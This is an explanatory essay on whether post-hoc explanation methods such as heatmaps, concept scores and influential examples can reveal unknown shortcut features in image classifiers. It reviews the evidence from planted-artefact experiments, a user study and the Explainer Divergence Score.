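# Detecting unknown spurious correlations by comparing explanations: when disagreement signals a problem

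## What is an unknown shortcut, and which explanations are being compared?

Image classifiers learn from labelled examples. To train one to detect pneumonia, engineers collect thousands of X-rays, each marked as showing pneumonia or not, and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. This procedure does not specify which part of the X-ray should matter, so the model can use any feature that helps predict the label, including some that have nothing to do with the lungs. A *spurious correlation* is a link between such a feature and the label that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. When a trained model relies on the feature, the feature is called a *shortcut*, and coming to rely on it is called *shortcut learning*.

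Some researchers hope that tools for explaining a trained model's predictions can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. One idea is that a mismatch between two explanations will reveal the shortcut. Whether it can depends a good deal on which two explanations are compared.

### The hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who takes over a trained model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images. For their experiments, they created such situations themselves. In one, they pasted an "MGH" tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to sort X-rays by bone age. Experimenters who add such a cue, called an *artefact*, know the right answer in advance.

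Calling a cue spurious requires a judgement about the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the model should go by the bird's body, but it would be the right cue if the task were to sort birds by habitat.

Shortcuts can arise in hospital data without an experimenter planting them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease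 ranks above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) The network reached 0.931 on new images pooled from the same two hospitals, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. The pooled score was higher than the score within either hospital, most likely because knowing where an X-ray comes from helps predict pneumonia in the pooled set.

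A follow-up experiment strongly supports that interpretation. Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of equal size that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on data from the two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641, respectively.

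This is why accuracy on similar data does not expose a shortcut. Test images usually come from the same pool as the training images, so the cue accompanies the label there too and relying on it raises the score. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures and trained a classifier on them. It reached an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures, but 0.79 on pictures where half of each class had the watermark. A classifier trained on that balanced set scored 0.89 on both, so the model with the shortcut looked better when tested on pictures like those it was trained on.

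A drop in accuracy on data from elsewhere can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, but it does not show which one. For example, the models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Other shortcuts work across hospitals, so accuracy may not drop at all. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube in place by the time of the X-ray, whichever hospital they are in. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated emergency room patient.

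### What makes a shortcut unknown

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to have learned human language. Hans was reading the faces of the people who questioned him, and he could not answer when he could not see a face. This was simple to test once somebody suspected he was using faces. Similarly, anyone who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag can cover it up and see whether the predictions change.

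An *unknown shortcut* is a shortcut that the person inspecting the model has not been told about and has not guessed. The cue may still be in plain view. At Mount Sinai, the archive stored portable X-rays from the emergency department with inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through images by hand, after a network had told emergency X-rays from ward X-rays without error. Other cues are invisible even to someone who looks for them. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can classify sex from brain scans, while clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible.

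### What the explainers output

A *post-hoc explainer* is a method that produces an explanation of an already trained model's predictions. Three families matter here.

A *heatmap*, or feature attribution, scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores appear as a coloured overlay. Some methods compute the scores by masking or altering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

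*Influential examples* are training examples ranked by their effect on one prediction. Examples with positive scores pushed the model towards the correct label, and those with negative scores pushed it away. The user gets a list of pictures but isn't told which part of each picture mattered.

A *concept-based explanation* describes a model's behavior in terms of properties that people have named. It can show how strongly a class depends on "stripes", or which named properties the model detects. In TCAV, the concept method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, the user supplies the list of concepts, so a cue that nobody has named cannot appear in the result.

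### Using a heatmap with and without a suspect

Suppose the engineer suspects the tag. She picks X-rays that contain it, computes heatmaps for the class that the tag accompanies, and checks whether they highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing both the images and the class this way. They certified their own models more directly, by pasting the artefact onto images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the artefact's class. A *spurious model* is one that such a test shows to rely on the artefact, and a *normal model* is one that it shows not to.

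Without that suspicion, she has no reason to choose X-rays with the tag, and on an X-ray without it the heatmap has no tag to mark. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this problem in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows, and left the test pictures unchanged. The model then classified many test sheep as cows because the square was missing. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, mainly highlighted the sheep, since it could only score what was present in the picture. Influential examples were more helpful because the top-ranked training pictures showed sheep with red squares, but someone still has to look at those pictures and find the square odd.

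She might still see the tag by chance. The heatmap would highlight it, but perhaps only because it is bright and has sharp edges. Clark and colleagues applied five heatmap methods to three groups of models: some trained with the watermark mostly on dogs, some with it on half of each class, and some with no watermarks. In every group, the watermarked area of a test picture received roughly twice the average importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or noise in training explained no more than 3% of the variation in that importance. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, produced a similar pattern. These experiments used small image tasks and the methods' default settings, so the result may not hold everywhere. Still, it means that a highlighted region alone doesn't show that a model relies on a shortcut.

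Published heatmaps need the same care. A widely reproduced heatmap from Zech and colleagues highlights the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, but it comes from a separate network that they trained to identify the hospital. Nobody showed that the pneumonia network relied on the token. The token was also largely unnecessary for identifying the hospital, since on average 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

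### Three comparisons

An engineer with only one heatmap has nothing to judge it against, so she naturally looks for a second explanation. She can use another explainer, another model, or an earlier stage of training. People sometimes call a difference in any of these cases "disagreement", but the three comparisons require different materials, and what a difference means depends on which comparison she makes.

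Changing the explainer takes the least work because it needs only one trained model, one input and a second method that gives the same type of output. *Disagreement between explainers* means that the methods explain the same prediction by the same model differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement. Twenty-one named a different set of top features, 19 named a feature that counts for the prediction in one explanation and against it in the other, and 18 named a different order among the top features. Almost all of them disregarded the raw scores because they considered them not comparable between methods.

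Such disagreement is common, and it can arise when nothing is wrong with the model or with either explainer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a two-feature example. Let the model compute

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

and take the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. To assign credit, a method needs a *value function*, a rule for what the model would output if some features were absent. Suppose that "absent" means "set to 0". Then neither feature achieves anything alone, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 0, and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint credit, gives each feature ½. Suppose instead that the method measures the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Only x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ gets none. Both answers are correct for the question that the method poses, and the model is the same throughout.

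*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning against trusting a single explanation without further checks. Such disagreement is a reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the model uses a shortcut. The paper adds that explanations in close agreement can all be wrong. In the watermark experiment, for example, all five methods highlighted the watermark even for models trained without watermarks.

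*Divergence between models* means that one explainer gives different outputs for different models on the same inputs. To learn anything from it, the engineer also needs reference models whose reliance on the cue is already known. The best-known proposal in this area, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), measures this kind of divergence. The score is a trained classifier's accuracy at telling whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal model. **It compares models, with one explainer at a time**, although its name suggests a comparison between explainers. Researchers can then rank explainers by their scores, but the method never compares a heatmap with a list of influential examples for the same prediction.

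The reference models are the hardest part to obtain, especially for an unknown shortcut, because training a model to be free of a cue ordinarily requires knowing the cue. Achara and colleagues compare the model under test with two others, one trained on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. If the tested model and the sex predictor rely on the same regions, they take this as evidence of a shortcut linked to sex. Nobody has to mark the regions in advance, and the cue may be invisible, but someone must have thought to check for a shortcut linked to sex, and the data must record sex.

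Two models' explanations can also differ for harmless reasons, such as different random starting values or different training images. The difference can even suggest that the wrong model relies on the shortcut. In the watermark experiment, the explanations gave the watermark more importance for models trained without watermarks than for models that had learned to use it.

The remaining option compares explanations of a single model at different points in its training, using the same explainer. This requires checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) trained two small language models on text classification for five epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed how much every token (a word or part of a word) contributed to the output on the same 500 texts. *Explanation drift* is one minus the rank correlation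 between the token scores of successive epochs, averaged over the texts. High drift means the model is still changing how much it relies on each token. It may be moving towards a shortcut or just learning the task.

Dhayalkar's summary measure is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over two consecutive epochs, is no higher than the median for the run. This was epoch 3 in every run, including those in which Dhayalkar had planted a give-away token in 80% of the training texts. The measure could hardly have separated shortcut runs from clean ones, because five epochs yield only four drift values. If these fall steadily, their median is the mean of the middle two, so the rule returns epoch 3 whatever the model has learned. The share of total attribution that fell on the planted token did reveal the shortcut, but computing that share requires knowing which token to measure.

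Explanations differ between explainers, between models, and between checkpoints of the same model, often for reasons unrelated to a shortcut such as a hospital tag. Which of these differences, if any, are evidence of a shortcut?

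## Can people find a shortcut from explanations if nobody has told them what to look for?

Before 2022, the evidence on this question conflicted. Some researchers had used heatmaps to expose shortcuts, for example by showing that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But in several user studies, people with similar tools struggled to identify what was wrong with a model. The researchers who succeeded had usually known or guessed the cue in advance, and Adebayo and colleagues suspected that their success depended on this. To test this, they compared explanations from models with and without planted shortcuts. They also showed explanations to 200 people and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts.

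They concluded that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are ineffective for detecting one that nobody suspects. Their experiments support the first conclusion better than the second.

### Planting the shortcuts

The models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The artefacts were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each appeared with only one class, such as the pre-puberty group in the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues treated the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. All three affect a specific part of the image, so the experimenters knew which pixels a correct heatmap should mark.

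Training on altered images does not guarantee that a model relies on the alteration, so they pasted the artefact onto images that lacked it and calculated a *spurious score*. For an artefact that accompanies class *j*:

spurious score = P(model predicts *j* with the artefact | model does not predict *j* without it)

If adding the tag moves 90 out of 100 such hand X-rays into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. Models with scores in between belong to neither group, so the results concern very strong shortcuts. A normal model may still rely on a spurious cue that nobody planted, as the researchers acknowledge.

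### What the three measures compare

*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) describes two options for someone who does not know the cue. She can list possible cues and test each one, which works only if the real cue is on her list and the explainer doesn't raise too many false alarms. Or she can look for anything that seems wrong in explanations of ordinary inputs, which works only if the shortcut affects those explanations too.

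Adebayo and colleagues defined a measure for each part of this problem. Each one is the similarity between two explanations.

| Measure | First explanation | Second explanation | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Spurious model, input with the artefact | An ideal explanation that marks only the artefact | The explainer reveals a known shortcut |
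| CCM (cause for concern) | Spurious model, input without the artefact | Normal model, same input | Nothing would alert the user |
| FAM (false alarm) | Normal model, input with the artefact | Spurious model, same input | A normal model could look spurious |

CCM and FAM both measure divergence between models. None of the three measures compares one explainer's output with another's.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which reflects how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. They called values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. In their reference tests, pairs of random noise images scored below 0.00023 and natural images scored below 0.005.

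### What the heatmaps revealed

They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods. The simplest uses the plain gradient at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. The table gives the results for two of the methods on the hand X-rays, averaged over models trained from different random starting values.

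| Artefact and method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When the experimenters knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heatmaps marked it fairly well. Guided backpropagation scored highest on all three tasks. The other methods scored about as well as the gradient method on the hand X-rays, but only 0.47 to 0.51 on the knee X-rays.

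The blur was much harder to detect. The heatmaps hardly resembled the ideal one (K-SSD values of 0.13 to 0.21), even though the experimenters knew exactly where to look. These numbers are in some doubt because the paper's appendix has a second set of results under an undefined label, "SISM-GT". For the gradient method, the SISM-GT value is close to the K-SSD value for the tag (0.68 and 0.65) but far from it for the blur (0.70 and 0.21). If the two labels refer to the same comparison, one of the blur results must be wrong.

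Even for the tag, a good K-SSD does not mean that a user can trust the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps from normal models with the ideal heatmap, which marks only the artefact. On hand X-rays with the tag, the gradient method scored 0.56 for normal models and 0.65 for spurious ones. On the dog pictures, it scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for spurious ones, so the heatmap matched the tag slightly better when the model did not rely on it. This comparison is stronger evidence of false alarms than FAM, because two heatmaps can resemble each other without either marking the tag.

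### Is a CCM of 0.37 high or low?

The claim about unknown shortcuts rests largely on CCM. Adebayo and colleagues interpret the CCM results as showing that heatmaps do not indicate an unknown tag or stripe. That is reasonable for guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps from spurious and normal models scored 0.75 on the hand X-rays. But the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across all the tasks with the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues classify values up to 0.4 as weak similarity. With those methods, the heatmaps from the two kinds of model looked quite different, even on images without the tag.

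The blur results make their interpretation harder to defend. CCM was lower for the blur than for the tag in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and task. If a low CCM meant that users would notice a problem, they would be more likely to notice the blur than the tag. The authors note that the CCM finding "reverses" for the blur, but they still conclude that all the methods struggle to indicate reliance on it. Their abstract also names the blur as an especially difficult case.

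To interpret these values, we also need the similarity between heatmaps from two *normal* models, since these can differ too. A score of 0.37 between a spurious and a normal model is a strong sign that something has changed if two normal models typically score 0.80 on the same X-ray, but it is no evidence of a shortcut if they also typically score 0.37.

The paper reports no such number in the main text or the appendix. Adebayo and colleagues could have computed it, since they trained five models in each category, which gives ten pairs of normal models to compare. The appendix shows heatmaps from normal models on ordinary X-rays but doesn't measure how much they vary. CCM therefore can't establish whether a shortcut affects heatmaps of ordinary images.

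Noise images are a poor substitute for this baseline, because heatmaps of the same picture can look alike for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared gradient heatmaps of clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The heatmaps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, which counts as moderate. But the correlation between the two networks' rankings of pixels by importance was 0.0013, or practically zero. A person might therefore find the heatmaps similar even though the rankings were almost unrelated.

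Another experiment in the 2020 paper comes closer to the missing baseline. It used networks trained to tell birds from dogs, and compared heatmaps of training pictures from a network that had learned the correct label for a picture with those from one that had learned the wrong label. SSIM ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so two networks trained in nearly the same way can evidently produce very similar heatmaps. This suggests that 0.37 on the hand X-rays is unusually low, but the evidence is weak because the two experiments used different pictures and networks.

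The same paper also suggests why guided backpropagation has a high CCM. When the researchers replaced the trained parameters in a network's upper layers with random ones, its guided-backpropagation heatmaps barely changed. A method this insensitive to the model will give similar heatmaps for spurious and normal models, whatever the shortcut, so its high CCM may be due to the method alone. Because such an insensitive method came first on K-SSD, that measure is a risky basis for choosing a heatmap method.

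CCM measures whether comparing a model with a normal one could reveal a difference. The engineer has no normal model to compare hers with, so even with a proper baseline, a low CCM would not mean that she could find the shortcut.

CCM makes her task too difficult in another respect, because it assumes that none of the images she inspects contains the artefact. The tag was on every pre-puberty X-ray in the training set, so she could easily come across a tagged image by chance. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a person could detect a shortcut by noticing the cue on an image that contains it. The measure for such images is K-SSD, which they present as the test for known cues.

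### Concepts and influential examples

TCAV, the concept method in the study, starts with a set of example images for each concept. It trains a simple classifier to separate those images from others using the network's internal activity. The classifier gives a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the concept, and TCAV measures how much a class score changes along that direction. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the parts a radiologist would examine to judge bone age: the wrist, the two forearm bones and three groups of finger joints. The experimenters could also add the tag, stripes or blur as concepts.

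They compared the concept scores of spurious and normal models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. When the concepts included the artefact, the test found a difference for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. With only the anatomical concepts, it found no difference for any artefact. Unlike the heatmaps, TCAV raised no false alarms for normal models.

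Adebayo and colleagues interpret the lack of a significant difference in the anatomical concepts as high similarity. But a non-significant result doesn't establish similarity, because the test may have missed a small difference, and they don't estimate how large a difference it could have detected.

Some methods, such as ACE, try to find concepts automatically, whereas TCAV depends on a user's list. ACE cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts, so it cannot detect a cue that the segmentation doesn't isolate. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the segmentation would isolate their artefacts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

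The researchers found influential examples using influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on a test image would change if a training image were given more weight. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on simpler linear models trained to imitate the originals. The outputs of the linear models and the originals had a correlation of 0.87.

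When the test image contained the artefact, a spurious model's top-ranked training images contained it more often than a normal model's did. This held for all three artefacts, including the blur. Someone who knew about the blur could therefore count the blurred images among the top-ranked ones, even though the heatmaps had barely marked the blur. But the user has to start from an image with the artefact and then recognise what the top-ranked images have in common.

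A common measure of quality for influential examples could mislead her. It is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class. Adebayo and colleagues found that this share rose in spurious models, probably because the artefact appeared only in pre-puberty X-rays, so a ranking full of tagged X-rays was also full of pre-puberty ones. A user who took matching classes as a sign of a sound model would trust the spurious model more.

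The heatmap results are similarity scores, while the results for concepts and influential examples come from significance tests, so they cannot show which type of explainer is best. Cardozo and colleagues designed their score to make that comparison possible.

### What 200 people did with the explanations

Similarity scores do not show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study in which 200 people judged models that classify dog breeds. Half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The group included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, and 52 people unfamiliar with the field. The experimenters told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues and called the others "blinded". Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, influential examples, or only the model's predictions. They then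 rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Spurious model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
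| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Blinded participants gave spurious models a median rating of 3 with every type of explanation and 4 without one, so explanations made them less willing to recommend these models. Participants who saw heatmaps or concepts still gave normal models a 4, so they weren't just being more cautious in general. But those who saw influential examples gave both kinds of model a 3, which doesn't suggest that they could tell the two apart.

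Reviewers can be less willing to recommend a model without rejecting it. A 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose reviewers all answered 3 might well deploy the model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore say that blinded participants did not conclusively reject spurious models with any of the methods. The only median below 3 was the 2 that informed participants gave spurious models after seeing the concept scores.

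The ratings of normal models make that result weaker evidence that a warning helps people use concept scores. In the concept group, informed participants gave normal models a median rating of 3, while blinded participants gave them a 4. The gap between normal and spurious models was one point for both. Judging by these medians, the warning made people stricter with both kinds of model but no better at telling them apart. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement.

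The significance tests do not settle the question either. The paper marks the blinded ratings of spurious models as statistically significant for all three explainers. It also marks the blinded ratings of normal models as significant, including two sets with the same median as the group that saw only predictions. The tests compared means, which can differ even when medians are equal, but the main results give only medians.

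A low rating doesn't show that a participant found the shortcut. For that, the participant would have to say that the model relies on the tag, or at least on something in the picture other than the dog. The experimenters asked for reasons but don't report how many people identified the shortcut. Some participants who gave a spurious model a 2 may have found it, while others may have disliked the explanation or taken the warning as a hint to be strict. Although the study's title is about detection, it measures trust in the model.

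The 2020 paper contains a smaller user study with a somewhat more encouraging result. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. In the spurious condition, each breed had its own background in the training pictures, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. According to Adebayo, the participants' introduction covered the breeds, the task and the interface. Participants gave the model trained on these pictures median ratings of 2 with gradient heatmaps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The normal model received 4, 4 and 3.

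The low ratings are hard to explain by the spurious model's predictions, which were right 99.1% of the time on test pictures with the same backgrounds. The normal model was right 91.0% of the time on ordinary pictures, so someone who judged only by the predicted breeds should have preferred the spurious model. Most participants also said that the spurious model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, for example highlighting a canyon instead of a beagle.

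This setting was more favourable than looking for an unknown tag in X-rays, because the cue filled the whole background of the test pictures and most people know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it stands. The complaint about the heatmap was also one of four ready-made answers, so the questionnaire may have prompted people to compare the heatmap with their expectations. Even so, some participants recommended the spurious model, and the group rejected it less firmly than models with other faults, such as wrong training labels. Participants mostly cited those models' obvious mistakes about the breed as their reason, but a model makes no such mistakes when its shortcut works on the test pictures.

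## How does the Explainer Divergence Score work?

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a guessing task to supply the baseline that CCM lacks and a common scale for all types of explanation. The task is to guess from a single explanation whether a spurious or a normal model produced it. If the two groups of models produce consistently different explanations, a guesser can do better than chance, whatever form the explanations take.

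A trained classifier guesses which of two groups of models an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used in its training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score measures how well an explainer's output separates the two groups for one dataset and one artefact, so an engineer can't compute an EDS for a single suspect model.

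### The procedure

Cardozo and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper at a workshop of the CIKM conference in October 2022. Their models had to name the shape in images from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. In each experiment, the artefact accompanied one shape. It was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or random noise over the whole picture. They first measured how the artefact's intensity affected the models' behaviour, and then trained the spurious models to rely on the artefact as much as possible.

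They computed the score as follows:

1. They split the images into three parts: 80% for training the models, 14% for training the classifier, and 6% for testing the classifier.
2. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on the first part, using different random starting values.
3. They set aside 30 models of each kind, which left 70 of each kind for training the classifier.
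4. They paired images from the second part with randomly chosen models from those 140, and computed an explanation for each pair. The label recorded whether the model was spurious or normal.
5. They trained the classifier to predict this label from the explanation.
6. They produced new explanations with the 60 held-out models and the third part of the images. The classifier's accuracy on these is the EDS.

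Training 200 models takes a lot of compute, but a single pair would not be enough, because a classifier trained on one spurious and one normal model could learn to recognise those two networks and nothing about the shortcut. Quirks of individual networks don't help it classify networks it hasn't seen. If the normal models' heatmaps vary so much that the spurious models' heatmaps fall within the same range, the classifier's score will stay close to 0.5.

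The researchers also report accuracy separately for four groups of images, based on whether the image belongs to the artefact's class and whether it contains the artefact. The two groups without the artefact match the situation CCM was meant to capture.

### What the classifier's loss measures

The Explainer Divergence Score is named after the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here, one distribution describes the explanations that spurious models produce, and the other describes those that normal models produce. If a fair coin decides which kind of model supplies an explanation, the divergence is the average amount of information that the explanation gives about which kind it came from. It is 0 bits if both kinds of model produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 bit if no explanation could come from both.

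To state this exactly, let p(x) be the true probability that explanation x came from a spurious model. The uncertainty that remains after someone has seen x is the binary entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is ½ and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Before seeing any explanation, the uncertainty is 1 bit, because the two kinds of model are equally common. The divergence is the average reduction:

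D_JS = 1 − average of h(p(x))

The classifier outputs its own estimate q(x) of this probability. Training minimises its *cross-entropy*, a loss that is −log₂ q(x) when the model was spurious and −log₂(1 − q(x)) when it was normal. For a given explanation, the expected loss is

−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) = h(p) + [p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probability and the estimate. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when q equals p. Averaging over all explanations gives the result that Cardozo and colleagues use:

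average loss = 1 − D_JS + average penalty for wrong estimates

The best possible classifier makes no wrong estimates, so its loss is exactly 1 − D_JS. Subtracting that loss from 1 would give the divergence in bits, whether the explanations are heatmaps or lists of training images.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible heatmaps, one that highlights the corner of the picture and one that doesn't. Spurious models produce the corner heatmap 90% of the time, and normal models produce it 10% of the time. Then p is 0.9 for the corner heatmap and 0.1 for the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases, and the divergence is 0.53 bits.

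### Why the score is an accuracy

Cardozo and colleagues found that their classifiers were usually not good enough for the penalty to be negligible. The loss also has no upper limit, which makes its average difficult to estimate. In the invented example, a classifier might output 0.9999 and 0.0001 where it should output 0.9 and 0.1. It would still be right 90% of the time, like the ideal classifier, but its average loss would be 1.33 bits. Subtracting this from 1 would give a divergence of −0.33 bits, which is impossible. This error comes entirely from the classifier's overconfidence, since the information in the heatmaps hasn't changed.

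They therefore report accuracy, which depends only on the decisions and has an obvious chance level. The drawback is that the score no longer estimates the divergence it is named after.

It can still provide a lower limit. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Let A be the set of explanations that the classifier labels as spurious. Spurious models produce explanations in A with probability P(A), and normal models with probability Q(A). Since the two kinds of model are equally common,

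accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

The total variation distance is at least P(A) − Q(A), which equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's errors to the uncertainty that remains, gives a similar lower bound of 1 − h(error rate) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

For example, influential examples scored 0.887 for the square artefact on dSprites. From this score we calculated two bounds that are not in the paper. The total variation distance is at least 2 × 0.887 − 1 = 0.774. The error rate is 0.113 and h(0.113) is about 0.51, so the divergence is at least about 0.49 bits. Someone who made full use of one of these explanations could therefore remove, on average, about half of the uncertainty about which kind of model produced it. These bounds treat 0.887 as the classifier's exact accuracy, although the paper's 95% confidence intervals for these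 scores extend up to 0.04 in each direction.

### A test with invented explainers

Nobody knows how much information a real explainer's explanations contain, so there is no right answer to check the score against. Cardozo and colleagues therefore invented explainers whose behaviour they could specify. The task was to tell hearts from ovals, and the stripe appeared with one of the two classes, which they call the spurious class.

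The ideal heatmap for a normal model always marks the shape. For a spurious model, it marks the stripe if the picture has one. If the picture has no stripe but belongs to the spurious class, it marks the place where the stripe would be. It marks the shape only if the picture has no stripe and belongs to the other class.

When the heatmap would mark the stripe or the place where it would be, the ideal top influential examples for the spurious model are striped pictures from the spurious class. The ideal concept explainer outputs the shape and whether a stripe is present. Both outputs are correct for a spurious model, but for a normal model the explainer always outputs "no stripe", even when there is one.

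The researchers also made a noisy version and an entirely random version of each explainer. K-SSD, CCM and FAM required a similarity measure for each type of explanation. For heatmaps, the researchers used SSIM, as Adebayo and colleagues had. For influential examples, they used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. For concepts, they used the negative distance between the outputs, so 0 means identical and lower values mean less similar.

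| Explainer | EDS | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Heatmap, noisy | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Heatmap, random | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Influential examples, ideal | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Influential examples, noisy | 0.668 | 0.587 | 0.712 | 0.656 |
| Influential examples, random | 0.515 | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
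| Concepts, ideal | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.500 |
| Concepts, noisy | 0.617 | −0.284 | −0.412 | −0.514 |
| Concepts, random | 0.491 | −0.494 | −0.481 | −0.509 |

The EDS falls as noise increases and ends near 0.5 for all three types of explanation. The other measures don't end at a common value. For example, a random explainer gets a CCM of 0.996 for heatmaps, 0.915 for influential examples and −0.481 for concepts. Ideal heatmaps score 0.991, so a reader can't tell from a CCM of 0.996 that the heatmaps are pure noise.

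The concept results show a further problem with CCM, which the paper does not discuss. If a lower CCM is better, the random concept explainer (−0.481) scores better than the ideal one (0.000), although neither contains any information about the shortcut on pictures without the stripe. The ideal explainer gives the same output for both kinds of model, while the random explainer's outputs differ by chance, and CCM does not separate chance differences from informative ones. The EDS on the same pictures is close to 0.5 for both explainers.

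Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that running a random baseline for each type of explainer would make the older measures easier to interpret, but it would not make them comparable across explainer types. On CCM, the ideal heatmaps score 0.005 below their random baseline and the ideal influential examples score 0.415 below theirs, yet the two have practically the same EDS.

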